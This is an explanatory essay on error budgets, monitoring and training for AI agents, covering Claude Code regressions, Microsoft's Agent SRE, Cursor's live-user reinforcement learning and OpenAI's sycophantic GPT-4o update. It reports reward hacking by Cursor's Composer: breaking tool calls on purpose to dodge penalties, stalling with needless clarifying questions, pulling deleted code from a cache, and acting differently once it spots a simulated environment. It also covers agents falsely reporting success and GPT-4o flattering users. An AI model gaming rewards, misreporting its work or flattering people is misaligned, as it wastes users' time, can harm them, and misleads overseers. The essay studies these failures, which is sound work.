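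Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously in production and to make them better at distinguishing working systems from broken ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes criticism from the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (automated checks of small pieces of code). His criticism applies more to the compiler bug than to the routing fault, which arose from how the live system distributed traffic.

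Similar problems appeared in Claude Code itself in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes that each affected a different part of the traffic at a different time. One was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent kept working while gradually losing the record of the reasons for its actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff.

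Another change was an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent worse at coding. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, saw no decline in its evaluations, and released it on 16 April. When the company investigated the complaints with broader evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. For any change that might make the model less capable, Anthropic now promises broader evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual release. The waiting period and gradual release would not have been enough on their own, because engineers watching only the original evaluations would still have seen no decline.

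## Proposals to extend error budgets to AI agents

Because a freeze on releases would do little to restrain an AI agent, engineers who want error budgets for agents propose restricting the agent itself. *The CASE Framework* sets the budget at

B = (1 − SLO) × N,

where N is the number of decisions the agent makes in the period. Ordinary failures count against it, and so do hallucinated actions, breaches of policy, actions outside the agent's permitted scope, and cost overruns. The agent's autonomy at time t is

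a(t) = g(remaining budget at time t),

where g can be any function that never decreases as the remaining budget grows. Operators may let the agent do more on its own while plenty of budget remains. As the budget shrinks, people review more of its work, and once the budget is gone, the agent gains no further freedom.

For the coding agent with 10,000 tasks a month and a 98% objective, B is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 failures, if each task counts as one decision. The framework doesn't specify g, so suppose the developer lets the agent work alone while more than 100 failures remain in the budget. At 100 or fewer, a person must approve any command that deletes or overwrites something, and at zero a person must approve everything. If the agent fails 160 tasks in the first half of the month, its burn rate is 1.6 and it has 40 failures left, so it needs approval to delete or overwrite anything.

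It matters a great deal whether an error budget counts decisions or tasks. If a task takes 20 decisions and a single wrong one makes it fail, an agent that gets 98% of its decisions right completes only 67% of its tasks (0.98²⁰), assuming that errors are independent. To complete 98% of its tasks, it would have to get 99.9% of its decisions right.

If an agent's autonomy depends on its error budget, it can regain autonomy without improving. When people start approving its commands, they prevent some failures, so the budget recovers. An agent that falsely reports success also keeps more autonomy than one that reports its failures honestly, unless someone else counts the failures.

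### Error budgets in code

The open-source package Agent SRE implements error budgets for AI agents. Microsoft announced it in April 2026 in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), as part of a larger set of tools for controlling agents. Developers set targets for indicators such as task success, choice of tools and cost per task, and the software counts good and bad events. Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent SRE Governance* (2025), lists four possible responses when a budget runs out: sending an alert, freezing deployments, slowing the agent down, or opening a circuit breaker, which blocks all further calls to the agent. By default, the software only sends an alert, and the agent keeps running.

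Microsoft's documents differ on how many policy violations to tolerate. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's technical blog, states that the system automatically restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy. An agent that takes 200,000 actions a month could therefore commit 2,000 violations without being restricted. The draft specification has a default target of 100% compliance, which leaves no error budget. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, the package's documentation, gives an example in which the software reverses a canary release after a single violation.

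The draft also contains two mistakes that would affect anyone who follows it literally. First, it treats a budget as exhausted once consumption equals or exceeds the total, so a budget of zero has run out before the agent does anything. Second, its formula for the burn rate divides the budget by the number of seconds in the period. An agent that fails at exactly the permitted rate over 30 days would therefore have a burn rate of about 2.6 million instead of 1, and almost any failure would set off the critical alarm.

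Agent SRE can also cause failures on purpose, such as tool timeouts, and stop the experiment if the agent's success rate falls too low. As with the Chubby outages, engineers choose the fault, so they don't learn which mistakes the agent would make on its own.

None of these proposals comes with results from use. Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests for the whole toolkit, but these show that the code works as intended, not that agents with budgets do less harm. *The CASE Framework* reports running its mechanisms in large companies but doesn't compare failures before and after. It also scores 35 publicly described agent deployments on a five-level maturity scale. Autonomy controlled by error budgets belongs to the highest level, and all 35 were in the lowest, although the scoring treated a lack of public evidence as a lack of capability.

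*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a related practice at Google. When an AI agent proposes a change to a live system, software assesses the risk, taking into account the state of the error budget, any current incidents and the time of day. This budget belongs to the service rather than the agent. If a network fault has used most of it, the software rates the agent's actions as riskier even though the agent did nothing wrong. That is sensible for protecting the service, but it gives little evidence of whether the agent deserves more autonomy.

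### Why one weighted total is not enough

*Evaluation Blindness* proposes budgets that depend on what the system is for. It allows one weighted failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as credit or medical triage, five for customer service, 20 for internal tools, and 100 for experiments whose output doesn't affect anyone outside. A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The paper recommends that lawyers, compliance staff, product managers and engineers agree on which class a system belongs to before anyone chooses a model.

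The paper gives the example of an imaginary bank whose credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month, with one critical failure and one high-severity failure. It reports that these failures use 50% of the budget and put the assistant in a warning state. By the paper's own formula they use 5%, because they count for five points out of a budget of 100. The correct figure shows a problem with the proposal, because an assistant in a class meant for the most serious decisions could make 33 critical errors a month without exceeding its budget.

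The weights also make six low-severity failures equal to one critical failure. If the coding agent counts as an internal tool, its 10,000 tasks give it a budget of 200 points. In a typical month, it uses 107.5 points on 181 failures that only waste time (0.5 points each) and 17 that do easily reversed damage (1 point each). The agent could then delete 30 databases, at 3 points each, and still be within budget, even though its 228 failures would exceed the unweighted limit of 200.

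Larger weights help only up to a point. In the earlier example, a misplaced file lost half an hour and a deleted database lost 1,000 hours, a ratio of 2,000 to 1 rather than 6 to 1. At that ratio, one deletion would count as 1,000 points and use up five months' budget at once. This amounts to a budget of zero for deletions and would be clearer if stated that way.

A developer can set a separate error budget for each severity of failure. It might allow 190 failures a month that only waste time and ten that do reversible damage, but none that permanently destroy data or expose private information. Treynor Sloss and Falzone also want a budget of zero for such losses at Google. Companies would have to sort failures by severity, but they can do that, and Anthropic already uses a severity scale for Claude Code's auto mode.

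A budget of zero commits the developer to stopping the agent after a single failure until people understand the cause, though it can't guarantee that no failure will happen. The developer also commits to relying on permissions and backups beforehand, since there is no acceptable number of failures to learn from. The class of failures with a zero budget has to be narrow, because operators would soon loosen or ignore the rules if every trivial breach stopped the agent.

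Thurgood describes a milder rule in Google's sample policy for catching one kind of failure even when the overall total looks healthy. If a single class of outage uses more than 20% of the error budget over a quarter, the team must plan a top-priority repair for the next quarter. That schedule suits minor recurring failures but is far too slow for failures as serious as deleted databases.

### Failures that no check reports

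All these budgets depend on someone noticing the failures, including those an agent reports as successes. *Evaluation Blindness* examined 36 public incidents involving AI systems and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning no alarm went off and people found out through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but all five failures of the evaluation systems themselves were. Public incidents tend to be severe, so the share of silent failures among ordinary ones could be quite different.

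*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, June 2026) shows in detail how this happens. It examines a personal-assistant agent system that had been running continuously since March, with about 40 scheduled jobs such as summarising notes and sending the results to a person. By June, the system also had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on whether it was following its rules. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic indicators looked normal. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading the output and noticing that something was wrong.

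Some of the checks were broken. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty instruction for each of these and recorded a pass. An error budget based on those 67 checks would have stayed full whatever the agent did. Wu routinely tested new checks by deliberately breaking whatever they were meant to protect, and found the problem only because one new check still passed.

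In another incident, a malformed character caused an error, and the error messages ended up in material that a language model was supposed to analyse. The model wrote a confident report about a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. A simple count of completed jobs would have included this job as a success.

Wu also reviewed 15 incidents and found that existing checks would have fully prevented none of them, but that checks added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again. One programming mistake that had been fixed in only one place reappeared in eight others two days later. When Wu turned the lesson from a failure into an automatic scan of all the code, that kind of failure did not recur during the study, although some of the scans had been in use for only weeks.

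The study covered one system with one attentive owner and deliberately left out failures that the tests had caught, so it can't show that people are generally better than tests at finding failures. It also leaves out any failure that nobody had noticed by June. The arrangement was unusually fair because the owner who decided how to run the system also put up with most of its mistakes and learned from them. When a company sells an agent to thousands of customers, the customers put up with most of the mistakes.

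### Correcting an automatic grader

If a coding agent does 10,000 tasks a month, people can't review them all, so its developer might have another model grade them. The grader will miss some failures and flag some good work. If people grade a random sample of the same tasks, the developer can estimate both kinds of error and correct the measured failure rate for them.

Let t be the true failure rate, d the share of real failures that the grader flags (the detection rate), and a the share of good tasks that it flags by mistake (the false alarm rate). The flagged rate f is then

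f = td + (1 − t)a,

and solving for t gives

t = (f − a) / (d − a).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the grader flags 6% of tasks, has a false alarm rate of 2% and detects 80% of failures, the true failure rate is 0.04 / 0.78, or about 5.1%. Of the coding agent's 600 flagged tasks, about 190 were fine, and the grader missed about 103 failures. The agent therefore failed about 513 tasks, more than two and a half times its budget of 200.

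The people grading the sample must also check unflagged tasks, or they will never find the failures that the grader missed. They also need a large sample when failures are rare. Suppose the agent fails exactly 2% of its tasks, the same grader flags 3.56% of them, and people grade 1,000 tasks to measure the false alarm rate. By chance, their estimate of that rate could fall anywhere between about 1.1% and 2.9%. The corrected failure rate would then be between 0.9% and 3.1%, so the developer couldn't tell whether the agent had used less than half its budget or one and a half times its budget.

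Counting the failures that people found in those 1,000 tasks would give about the same precision, with a range of 1.1% to 2.9%. The automatic grader is therefore worth using mainly if its error rates stay stable long enough to reuse in later months. These rates may change because a new version of the agent can fail in ways that the grader detects less often. A new version of the grader can also make different mistakes. For that reason, tianpan.co's blog post *Agent SLOs Without Ground Truth* recommends checking graders against people every quarter.

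Google does something similar with agents that respond to outages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of labels: those from automatic rules, those from programs calibrated against human judgement, and those verified by experts. Before engineers let an agent act in production, they use the expert-verified labels to estimate how far its measured precision is from its true precision.

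Grading by people takes time, and a budget that is weeks out of date can't be used to halt changes in time. tianpan.co suggests keeping two budgets. One uses quick signals, such as how often users rephrase a request, and the other uses the graded sample and is updated weekly. If the quick signals look fine but the graded sample exceeds its budget, the team freezes changes and fixes the quick signals. If the graded sample arrives too late, the team treats the lack of reliable information as an incident in its own right.

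### Failures that arrive together

A monthly budget is easiest to interpret when failures are independent. An agent with an independent 2% chance of failing each of its 10,000 monthly tasks will have between about 172 and 228 failures in 95% of months. But many agents share the same model, instructions and outside software, so one change can break many tasks at once. If an update makes the coding agent fail 30% of its tasks, the agent will fail about 100 times a day and use up the month's budget in two days.

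Such shared causes are common. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and traced 21.9% of them to dependency drift, in which outside software changes and the agent's code no longer works with it. The study did not measure how many tasks each fault broke, but a change in a widely used library can affect every agent that depends on it. In Wu's system, an automated tool inserted the same faulty line into eight jobs, so all eight skipped a new safety check, yet every test still passed.

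Failures can also cause further failures. *The CASE Framework* describes a hypothetical group of agents in which one mistakes a harmless login for a stolen password and records this in shared memory. Other agents read it and start locking people out of their accounts, while each agent's dashboard looks healthy. If each failure causes k more on average, and k is below 1, one original failure leads to 1/(1 − k) failures in total. That is two failures when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. The framework recommends keeping k below 1 by isolating groups of agents from one another and using different models for critical work so that they don't all make the same mistake.

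Automatic cut-offs can let many failures through during a burst. In Microsoft's draft, the circuit breaker adds one to a counter for each failure, subtracts one for each success (stopping at zero), and opens when the counter reaches five. If every task fails, it opens after five tasks. If 30% fail at random, successes keep lowering the counter, and the breaker takes about 286 tasks on average to open, including about 86 failures. Each agent has its own breaker, so a company running many copies could see about 86 failures from each. At this failure rate, a correctly calculated burn rate would be 15, above the draft's threshold of 10 for a critical alert.

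Developers also learn much less from a burst of failures than from the same number of unrelated ones. If one bad update causes 200 failures, an engineer may need to read only the first five to find the cause, and the other 195 harm users while adding almost no knowledge. A developer who tolerates failures to learn from them should therefore limit how many may come from any one cause, as well as how many may happen in a month.

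## Cursor's coding models, trained on live users

Training a model on failures requires many similar examples, because any single failure is a poor guide to how the model should change. An engineer, by contrast, learns little from the hundredth failure with the same cause. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the fullest account of training models on production failures. It has used users' reactions to train Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, a coding agent.

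### Tab

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model predicts what they will do next. If it shows a suggestion, they can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to ignore it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

Bad suggestions distract programmers, so it is better to show nothing when the code contains too little information to predict the next edit. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a separate filter for this, a small statistical model that scored each situation from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used online reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates a model using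 rewards computed from its recent behaviour with real users.

Cursor's engineers explain the idea with a simplified reward. Tab gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show a suggestion above that threshold and otherwise show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

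To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. "Policy" is the technical term for whatever chooses the actions, here the Tab model, and the gradient is the direction in which to change its weights. In its simplest form, the formula is

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)].

As before, J(θ) is the average reward for a model with weights θ, and R is the reward for action a in situation s. The new term, π(a | s), is the probability that the model takes that action in that situation. For each suggestion, the algorithm calculates the small change in the weights that would have made the suggestion more likely, then multiplies that change by the reward. The reward is 0.75 for an acceptance, which makes similar suggestions more likely, and −0.25 for a rejection, which makes them less likely. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, its average reward is +0.15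 and the model will make more of them, whereas at 10% the average is −0.15 and the model will make fewer.

The E is an average over the current model's actions, so the method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by that model. Records from before an update overrepresent the mistakes that the update made rarer, so Cursor sends each new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to users and collects fresh reactions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles about 25 to 33 million requests.

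The model also explores on a very small scale. It picks its suggestions partly at random, because the algorithm can't learn that users like an unusual suggestion if nobody ever sees one. Cursor could learn some of the same things without bothering anyone by hiding a suggestion and checking whether the programmer then typed it anyway. But programmers often accept code that they wouldn't have written exactly that way, and this test would count those suggestions as failures.

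The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement comes from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. For example, if users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 750, they would now see 790, accept about 253 and reject about 537.

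This is about as favourable a case for permitting failures as one could find. Rejecting a suggestion takes a moment's attention and changes nothing in the user's code. Users react within seconds, and the person who gets a bad suggestion also uses the improved product a few hours later.

### How a reward sets the tolerated failure rate

The 25% threshold follows from the two numbers in the reward, and the same reasoning applies to any agent that can choose between acting and doing nothing. Let G be the gain if an action succeeds and L the loss if it fails. Acting pays when

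pG − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L / (L + G).

With Cursor's numbers, L / (L + G) is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or 25%. The result depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so whoever writes the reward decides how likely an action can be to fail before the agent should hold back. At Google, managers and engineers negotiate the tolerated failure rate and sign a policy, while Cursor's engineers set the rate for Tab in the training code, where users can't see it.

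A threshold like this applies to each action separately, so it isn't an error budget, which limits the total number of errors. If Tab's suggestions had chances of acceptance spread evenly between 25% and 100%, users would reject 37.5% of them. If the work became harder and users rejected half, the reward would affect only the next update and would not stop Tab from making suggestions in the meantime.

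The formula also shows how much harm a reward can do if it ignores the severity of failures. Suppose a finished task saves a user one hour. If a failure loses the user half an hour, as with the misplaced files in the earlier example, the agent should act when its chance of success is above 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. If a failure destroys a database and loses the user 1,000 hours, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%. A developer who scored both failures as half an hour would train the agent to attempt a database operation with a 40% chance of success, and users would lose an average of about 600 hours per attempt. Scoring the failures correctly would solve only part of the problem, because the agent might have to destroy many databases before it could tell a 99.9% chance of success from a 99% chance.

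### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer reads and edits files, searches code and runs commands, so its failures can do more harm than a bad suggestion. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how Cursor had extended Tab's method to Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from users' work with the current checkpoint, and software turns the users' responses into rewards. The training algorithm then adjusts all the model's weights. Engineers run a set of tests to check that the new checkpoint isn't significantly worse at anything, and release it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

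The new versions go to people who use Auto, which lets Cursor choose a model for them. The tests include CursorBench, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from real coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. Because the tasks don't come from public code, the answers aren't in any model's training data. Many of the tasks are vaguely worded, as real requests are.

At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out 144 versions in 30 days. That pace is too fast for the waiting periods that CrowdStrike and Anthropic adopted after their failures, and safety tests go out of date within hours. Testing each version only against the one before could also miss a slow decline. If every release made the model 0.05% worse at something, no test would detect the difference, but after 144 releases the model would be 7% worse. Engineers can catch such a decline by also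 comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. For the coding agent with 200 failures a month, a 3.13% reduction would mean about six fewer failures. Gains this small are also hard to detect without a lot of traffic. If one task in ten normally drew a dissatisfied reply, a developer would need about 142,000 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.13% fall. The developer with 10,000 tasks a month would have to run the test for more than two years.

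Cursor ran these tests itself and published the results without sample sizes or margins of error. Two of the three measurements are very close to what Cursor trains on, so they mostly confirm that training raised the reward with new users, and are weaker evidence that the code got better.

### Two ways Composer avoided penalties

Composer found ways to avoid low rewards without doing better work. When it calls a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, it sometimes writes the call incorrectly and the tool can't run. Cursor's engineers originally discarded such examples from the training data. Composer then learned to write broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

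Composer could learn to make broken calls without being rewarded for them, because discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Each time a real attempt at a hard task failed, the algorithm made such attempts less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, the other actions became more likely, including the broken call. Tab's reward for showing nothing works the same way. It produced the behaviour Cursor wanted there, because Tab's users hadn't asked for a suggestion, whereas Composer's users didn't get something they had asked for.

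Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem. They fixed it by counting broken calls as negative examples. The threshold formula shows what such a change does. If avoiding the task costs c instead of nothing, then attempting it pays when

p > (L − c) / (L + G).

With Tab's numbers, the threshold is 25% when c = 0. If a broken call is penalized as much as a failed attempt, c is 0.25 and the threshold falls to zero, so the model should always make an attempt. That removes the reason to break a call deliberately. But if the same penalty applied to an agent that honestly reported it couldn't do the task, the agent would do better to try something with a very small chance of success.

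The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise as a fault, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and doesn't want it to edit code too eagerly. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions Composer asked, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable.

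A sensible penalty for a question lies between zero and the penalty for a failure. With c = 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of 15%, so the model would attempt tasks with a 20% chance of success that it would avoid if questions carried no penalty. The right value depends on how much the user minds being asked. A programmer who is watching the screen may mind much less than one who returns from lunch to find a question instead of a finished task.

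### Whether users make reward hacking easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues accept that training with live users increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores their reactions. They also argue that such hacking is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users want their work done and will object if it isn't. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

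The argument depends heavily on that "if", because reward hacking happens only where the reward fails to capture what users want. Cursor's examples don't support the claim very well either. Broken calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have shown it. Engineers noticed the needless questions by watching the editing rate, which they could also have done in a simulation.

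Cursor has caught similar behaviour in simulations. In one training exercise, the model must reimplement a feature that has been removed from a program. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and another time reconstructed a missing interface by decompiling a program. Engineers found and diagnosed both cases with the help of software that monitored the training runs, and no user was involved. While training Composer 2, engineers also noticed that the model had begun to write long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and they corrected this by adding a reward.

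Live users can judge an agent's work without relying on the developer's idea of the task, which a simulation can't do. Their judgement works for failures that they notice quickly and dislike, but it works badly when an agent falsely reports success and the user believes it. Users may even prefer the worse behaviour, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in 2025. Calling a reward hack a bug report also overlooks that the users who supply the report have lost time to the bug.

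### Real users and simulated ones

Cursor's better argument for training on live users is that they are hard to simulate. A developer can reproduce the computer a coding agent runs on almost perfectly, which is why reinforcement learning has worked better for coding than for robotics. It is much harder to simulate the person who gives the instructions, changes their mind and judges the result. Some researchers train models to do this, but the models make errors, and an agent trained with them will partly learn behavior that suits the simulated user rather than real ones.

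Agents may also behave differently in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and will then try tricks that earn a better reward. A developer with only simulated results could be misled about how the agent would behave in production.

Still, Composer learned most of its skill without live users. Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 36.0 on CursorBench. Further training on code, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, raised this to 61.3. Each copy of the agent worked in its own virtual machine with controlled internet access, so its mistakes could not damage anyone's files. The score isn't comparable with a 2.28% rise in the edits that users keep, but it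 suggests that a developer can first let an agent make its worst mistakes in a sandbox, then use live reactions only for what it can't learn there, such as what people mean by a vague request.

### What acceptance doesn't measure

Cursor's users typically respond within an hour of an edit. Faults that take longer to appear don't affect the reward, and these include many serious ones, such as security flaws, errors that occur only under heavy traffic, and code that nobody can maintain a year later.

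The reward can also favour such faults. Suppose Composer can write a database query in a short way that lets attackers read other people's records, or in a longer, safe way. Users accept the short version 90% of the time and the safe one 85% of the time, because the safe one takes longer to read. With Tab's simplified reward, the short version averages 0.65 and the safe one 0.60, so training will gradually make the flaw more common. The people whose records leak may never have heard of Cursor and cannot reject the edit.

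Tests before release could catch this if they looked for security flaws, and a developer can include a separate penalty for insecure code. Cursor also sells tools for finding such problems later. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, September 2026) announced one program that looks for security flaws in a customer's code and another that monitors each change after release and acts if something gets worse. Results from such tools could in principle go back into training as a delayed reward. But by then the model might be dozens of versions newer, and the data would no longer be on-policy.

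A user's acceptance of the agent's work is also an unreliable sign that its commands did no harm. The user may accept the work without noticing that a command deleted files outside the project.

### What users know and can refuse

Users can stop Cursor from training on their code by turning on Privacy Mode. If they leave it off, the company may use and store their code, prompts and "editor actions" to improve its features and train its models, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same wording on 9 September 2026, a few weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor.

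Users can choose whether to allow training, but some make the choice without noticing. Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, explains that new users choose when they create an account, and admits to having allowed training by accident. For teams, Privacy Mode is on by default for all members, and administrators can prevent anyone from switching it off, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. The training data therefore presumably come mostly from individuals, while companies that contribute nothing benefit from the same improvements.

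Users who read the notice learn that Cursor may train on their actions, but not that the agent may change several times a day or that the company treats their annoyance as a measurement. Cursor explains both on its research blog. Privacy Mode controls only what Cursor does with data. A user who switches it on no longer helps to train the model, but can presumably still receive a version that is a few hours old and has an undiscovered fault. To avoid such versions, they would have to choose a different model.

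### Whether later versions kept the method

Cursor's accounts of its later Composer models concentrate on simulated training. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning in simulations of real sessions and doesn't discuss training on live users. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and its announcement doesn't mention live training either. These omissions are weak evidence that Cursor stopped live training. It had applied the method to Composer 1.5 when that model was already in use, so an account of how it built a later model before release might well leave the method out.

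Since then, Composer has largely given way to Grok, the family of models from SpaceX's AI division. Moon (2026) reported on the first joint model in July, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026). By the end of November the product had been renamed Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. It is unclear whether Cursor still updates any model from users' reactions every few hours.

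The method will become harder to use as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They hope the feedback, though rarer, will be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But one verdict on several hundred actions gives the algorithm very little information about which of them were wrong.

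Cursor's partial solution for Composer 2.5 was to correct individual steps. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, engineers inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next action. They then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This method targets a single mistake in a long task, but whoever writes the hint must already know what the model should have done.

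## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

Tab's users can reject a bad suggestion within seconds, so their reactions are a fairly good guide to its quality. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on similar reactions and got a model that flattered people. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing an update to it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided, from what it had seen, to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

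Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken reports that, according to one user, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for stopping their medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Another user described steering a trolley away from a toaster and into several animals, and ChatGPT praised their priorities.

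### How approval became a reward

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The weight on each score shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

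A simple model shows how that can happen. Let the total reward be

R = (1 − w)Q + wU,

where Q is the main reward, U is users' approval and w is the weight on approval. Compared with an honest answer, a flattering one loses an amount a of Q and gains an amount b of U. Flattery therefore earns more when

w > a / (a + b).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, the threshold is 0.33, so raising w from 0.2 to 0.3 does no harm. If better memory lets the model tailor its praise and so raises b to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.29, which is also harmless while w is 0.2. But if the developer makes both changes, w exceeds the threshold and training rewards flattery, even though each change would have passed a separate test. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

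### What each check found

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of problems and conversations, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

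OpenAI then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people given this version, which staff called HH, were also more likely to come back every day.

Only the expert testers had doubts, and some of them told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the experts had identified the fault before release. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test liked the model, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

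### Why a bigger trial would not have caught it

A staged release can catch a fault only if the fault worsens something the engineers measure, and this one improved the measurements. Testing more users reduces random error, but it can't correct a measure that improves when the model gets worse, so a test ten times as large would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. Anthropic's faults of August 2025 were hard to see because the evaluations were noisy, whereas OpenAI's fault may have shown up clearly in its data as an improvement.

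Experiments confirm that people tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The other person in the conflict bears some of that harm but can't rate the model's answers.

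*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real use of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, or to lead the user to hand over personal decisions to the model, received more thumbs-up than the baseline. The study mostly measured potential harm, and severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

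It is less obvious why users objected so quickly once everyone had the update. Part of the reason may be the number of users. If one user in 10,000 is annoyed enough to post a screenshot, a test on 100,000 people produces ten scattered complaints, while a release to 500 million produces 50,000 that people can compare. Users may also enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating when it is repeated, which a rating of a single answer won't capture. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, but a longer test would also have needed a better measure, because daily return visits favoured HH too.

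### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

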